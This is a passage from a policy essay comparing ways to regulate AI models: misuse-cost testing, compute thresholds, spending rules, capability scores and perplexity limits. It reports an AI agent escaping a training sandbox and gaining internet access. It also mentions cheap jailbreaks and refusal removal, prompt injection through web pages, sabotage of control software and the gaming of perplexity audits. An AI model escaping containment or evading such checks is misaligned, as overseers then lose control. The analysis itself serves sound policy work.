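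The biology results depend on how fast misuse costs are assumed to fall. If they fell threefold a year, the small model's projected cost would be $120,000 and it would pass. If they fell tenfold, the evidence for the filtered model would show only that its projected cost is at least $42,000, and testers would need a budget of about $4 million to show that it passes. In hacking, the rate matters only for the hosted model with stronger safeguards. At the tenfold rate, the evidence would show only that its projected cost is at least about $52,400, so it would no longer pass unless testers spent about $174,000 without finding a way to misuse it. Nobody has measured how fast misuse costs fall, so the drafters would have to choose a rate on thin evidence, and their choice would decide some cases.

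Both open-weight developers could still offer their models as hosted services if the models passed the six-month test. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have applied the same duties to both large models and none to the small one.

### Objections to the rule

Developers can calculate training compute before they start, but nobody can measure a model's misuse cost until the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training, and may not be settled until training ends. A rule about who may train a model would therefore not work if it were based on misuse cost. A rule about release can apply to the finished model, and a developer who knows the test in advance can prepare for it, for example by filtering the training data or testing partly trained versions. But a company that has already spent $500 million on training will push hard for its model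 to pass. It may also use the model internally long before anyone tests it.

Weak testing favours the developer, because a measured cost is only an upper bound on the true cost of misuse, and missing a cheaper route can make a model look safer than it is. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, raises a related problem with proposals for licensed private bodies to certify AI systems. The companies they assess would pay them, much as bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies. For this reason, the regulator chooses the testers in the illustrative rule. If two teams each have an independent 60% chance of finding the cheapest route, there is an 84% chance that at least one will, though the benefit of a second team is smaller if both use the same methods. The regulator could also pay a bonus for each cheaper route found, and occasionally give the teams a model with a known weakness,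 without telling them, to see if they find it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, developers will avoid looking for them. Compulsory testing by outsiders removes much of this incentive, because the outsiders may find those properties even if the developer doesn't look. The developer could still keep quiet about weaknesses its own staff had found, so the law would have to require it to hand over internal test results.

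Outsiders would find it hard to check the testers' work. When the nonprofit METR examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence. Tests of misuse cost would probably need at least as much secrecy, because the best evidence that misuse costs little is a working attack.

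A single new attack can make a test result obsolete. This is manageable for a hosted model. The rule could let the developer keep its permission if it blocked the attack within, say, two weeks and passed a retest. A developer who tested in good faith would then know what the law required when a new attack appeared.

The developer of an open-weight model has no such remedy. The two-year margin allows for a steady fall in costs but not a sudden one. Suppose a group spends $2.5 million teaching the filtered model the missing biology, then posts the altered copy online. A novice would then pay little more than the $20,000 for premises and materials, which is within the budget. The rule misses this because it counts the cost of altering the model as if each novice paid it alone.

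The drafters could instead assume that somebody will always share an altered copy, but then hardly any capable open-weight model would pass. Model testing can't show whether a group would spend $2.5 million and give away the result, because that depends on people's motives.

Publishing the measured costs might also help attackers choose a target. If a regulator announced that one model costs $50 to jailbreak and another more than $150,000, criminals would know which to attack first. The regulator could publish only whether a model passed and give the exact figure to the developer. It could also delay publication until the developer had fixed the weakness, but this may not help with an open-weight model, because the developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded. If the figures stayed secret, though, customers couldn't compare safeguards and companies would feel less pressure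 to improve them. FAR.AI has already published dollar figures without disclosing the attacks, so some testers evidently think the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks.

Testing could be too expensive for small developers. The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* argues that broad AI rules favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance departments. A $2.2 million test would be a minor expense for a company that spent $500 million on training, but it would more than triple the cost of a model that took $1 million to train.

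But most tests needn't cost that much. Testers can stop as soon as they find a route that makes the model fail, which might take a few days for the small distilled model. They can also stop early if the model is useless for the harmful task even when it doesn't refuse and has good tools. Only models between these extremes need the full budget. The regulator could base its fees on revenue, so that large companies paid for most of the testing.

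The most serious practical objection is that nearly every capable open-weight model might fail. Removing refusals is cheap, filtering doesn't prevent hacking, and a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to attackers and defenders alike. The rule would then effectively ban open release above a certain level of ability, without a vote on such a ban. A ban could also deprive defenders of good tools, and Stout argues that the spread of defensive AI is central to managing misuse.

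One reply is that a ban would be justified if the tests were right, since it would only deny novices an ability they couldn't otherwise afford. This argument is more convincing for biology than for hacking, where defenders can fix flaws if they have time. A legislature could shorten the protected period for hacking, or let developers publish weights after giving defenders several months of early access. It could also exempt a model that adds nothing to what is already public, but then developers could again use each release to justify the next.

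None of these choices would affect models from countries without the rule. If a foreign developer published a model that didn't meet the rule's standard, people everywhere could still download it. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider stricter controls on possessing and using powerful models, but warn that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination.

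### Harms without an attacker

Misuse cost has no meaning if nobody is trying to misuse the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a research model had gained limited internet access and that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

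The danger here came from the agent's behaviour and from a failure of containment. Refusals and account bans don't keep an agent inside a sandbox, so a model could have a misuse cost of $100 million and still escape. To assess this risk, testers would need to find out how often a model exceeds its instructions, whether staff notice, and how quickly they can stop it. The illustrative rule would also apply too late, because it takes effect only when a developer wants to release a model.

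A misuse-cost rule would also miss ordinary accidents. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in a million tasks and handles 50 million tasks a day will make about 50 serious mistakes daily, however well its safeguards against misuse work. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a failure in a widely used AI system could disrupt businesses throughout the economy even if the model itself has no catastrophic abilities. They include failures that an attacker causes by hiding instructions in a web page that someone else's agent reads. A misuse-cost rule could cover that attack, but only if its drafters listed it as a harm.

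A developer can also create risks through its own use of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that uses a powerful unreleased model to make money on financial markets. Other risks don't arise from any one model. A foreign government might steal a company's training methods and build its own powerful system, or an employee might sabotage the software that keeps the company's AI under control.

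Separate proposals try to make such risks visible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents working on company systems, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include outside evaluators with access like an employee's and a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves, both of which a company would need even if it had perfect protection against outside misuse.

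### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for a law on large developers covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development, though they stress that the figure is only an example. A covered company might have to report regularly on new dangerous abilities in any of its models, including unreleased ones, and on how it protects its secrets and guards against sabotage.

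Spending is simpler to define than training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether developers should count a failed training run that they restart from an earlier point, or the computation a model uses if it keeps learning after release. They also ask what happens if an AI system above the threshold discovers a better design and the company uses that design to train a model below the threshold. Under a law that covers companies, regulators don't need to answer these questions or decide when a changed model counts as new. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat firms under common control as one.

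A company-based law could also control how developers divide their computing power. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70% to serving outside customers and 25% to safety work that others can inspect. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. Such a rule would limit progress inside a company but wouldn't raise the cost of misusing any existing model.

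The main weakness of rules for companies is that smaller companies can release dangerous models too. The developer of the small distilled model in the example might spend $5 million a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough once dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leading ones, and say they have no very good answer for that case.

### Capability scores

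A general capability score measures what a model can do after all its training, including reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They predicted text about equally well after pre-training, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A rule based only on pre-training would have rated them about the same.

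A model can still have one dangerous skill that isn't apparent from a score averaged over many subjects. The score also doesn't measure safeguards, so a developer could add excellent filters or publish the weights without changing it. A high score is therefore a good reason to test a model further but a poor basis for deciding how to release it.

The Regulatory Review proposes rules for specific "threshold-crossing capabilities", which let attackers do what was previously impossible or practical only for a few well-funded groups. It gives the example of people with little scientific training designing biological weapons. It also acknowledges that reasonable people may disagree about borderline cases, some of which misuse cost could help settle. If a model cuts the cost of a crime from $5 million to $50,000, many more people can afford it. A drop from $500 to $400 mostly makes an existing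 problem slightly worse.

### The perplexity limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how well models may predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. For a passage of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ ]

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a floor.

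*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural. Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to pass a limit until they get better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, they backed perplexity as a shared measure but didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

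Comparing models from different companies requires correcting for how they split text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, so the second looks much better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment isn't hard.

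Cheating is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never outputs the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing the letter is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree about what counts as cheating. For instance, a company could have honest reasons to change how it divides text into tokens.

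The limit also doesn't restrict reinforcement learning, and Larsen and colleagues think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use. If someone stole these, or the limit ended, progress could suddenly jump. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a delay is useful and a first standard could be improved. They would prefer to add a neutral referee and limits on algorithmic progress.

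A perplexity limit might slow the arrival of new dangers, but it wouldn't control misuse of the abilities models already have. The small distilled model would be far from any limit on the most advanced models. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training wouldn't affect its perplexity.

| Basis of the rule | When it is known | Reflects safeguards? | Can cover internal use? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
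| Training compute | Before training | No | Yes | Efficiently trained and distilled models |
| Misuse cost | After training | Yes | No | Harms without an attacker |
| Company spending | Before training | No | Yes | Small companies' models |
| Capability score | After training | No | Yes | Narrow skills and weak safeguards |
| Perplexity | After pre-training | No | Yes | Later training and smaller models |

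### Compute first, then misuse cost

A two-step rule would use training compute to select models for testing, then use misuse cost to decide how developers may release them. Ansari supports the first step, calling compute thresholds a useful pre-screen but not a complete system of regulation.

The first step could use the existing threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP or a lower one. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently and so has more capable models between the two thresholds.

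In the three invented cases, both thresholds select the two large models and miss the small distilled one. The small model is the only one that failed on both harms, but its developer could publish the weights without testing it.

Better testing can't catch dangerous models if the filter that chooses which models to test leaves them out. Suppose 20 of the 200 models released in a year are dangerously cheap to misuse. If the filter selects 30 models, including 12 of the dangerous ones, and testers correctly fail 90% of those 12, they catch about 11 of the 20. Even perfect testing would catch only 12.

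| | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| Perfect testers, same filter | 12 | 8 |
| Same testers, filter selects 18 of the dangerous models | 16.2 | 3.8 |

Perfecting the tests would stop about one more dangerous model, while improving the filter would stop more than five. The regulator could improve the filter by lowering the threshold, but would then have to test many more harmless models.

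Other ways of selecting models could be cheaper. The regulator could require a test for any model distilled from one that had needed a test, or for any model with a high capability score. It could also run a quick check on new open-weight models, which it can download without the developer's help. Checking 1,000 models at $500 each would cost $500,000, less than a quarter of the price of one full test for open release. The law would need to let the regulator order a full test when a quick check gave worrying results, much as the European Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold. But the order would come too late to prevent copying of a model whose weights are already public.

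Even this stronger rule would miss a small model that does badly on the quick check but becomes dangerous when someone runs it for much longer or fine-tunes it on private data. It could also miss a specialised biology model that scores poorly on general tests.

Dangerous combinations of models are harder to detect. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a powerful agent that lacks certain dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own test, but someone who used them together could get both the skill and the data. They also question whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Testers could try the most obvious combinations, but even 100 models form 4,950 possible pairs.

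The rule would also miss models that only a richer attacker could misuse. The drafters could set the rule for a richer attacker, but the cost of testing would rise with the attacker's budget. For an attacker with $1 million, the same formula requires a minimum misuse cost today of about $4.9 million for a hosted model and $72 million for an open-weight one, if AI can lower the whole cost. Few testers could afford to search for attacks that expensive, so a pass would mostly reflect the limits of the testers' budgets.
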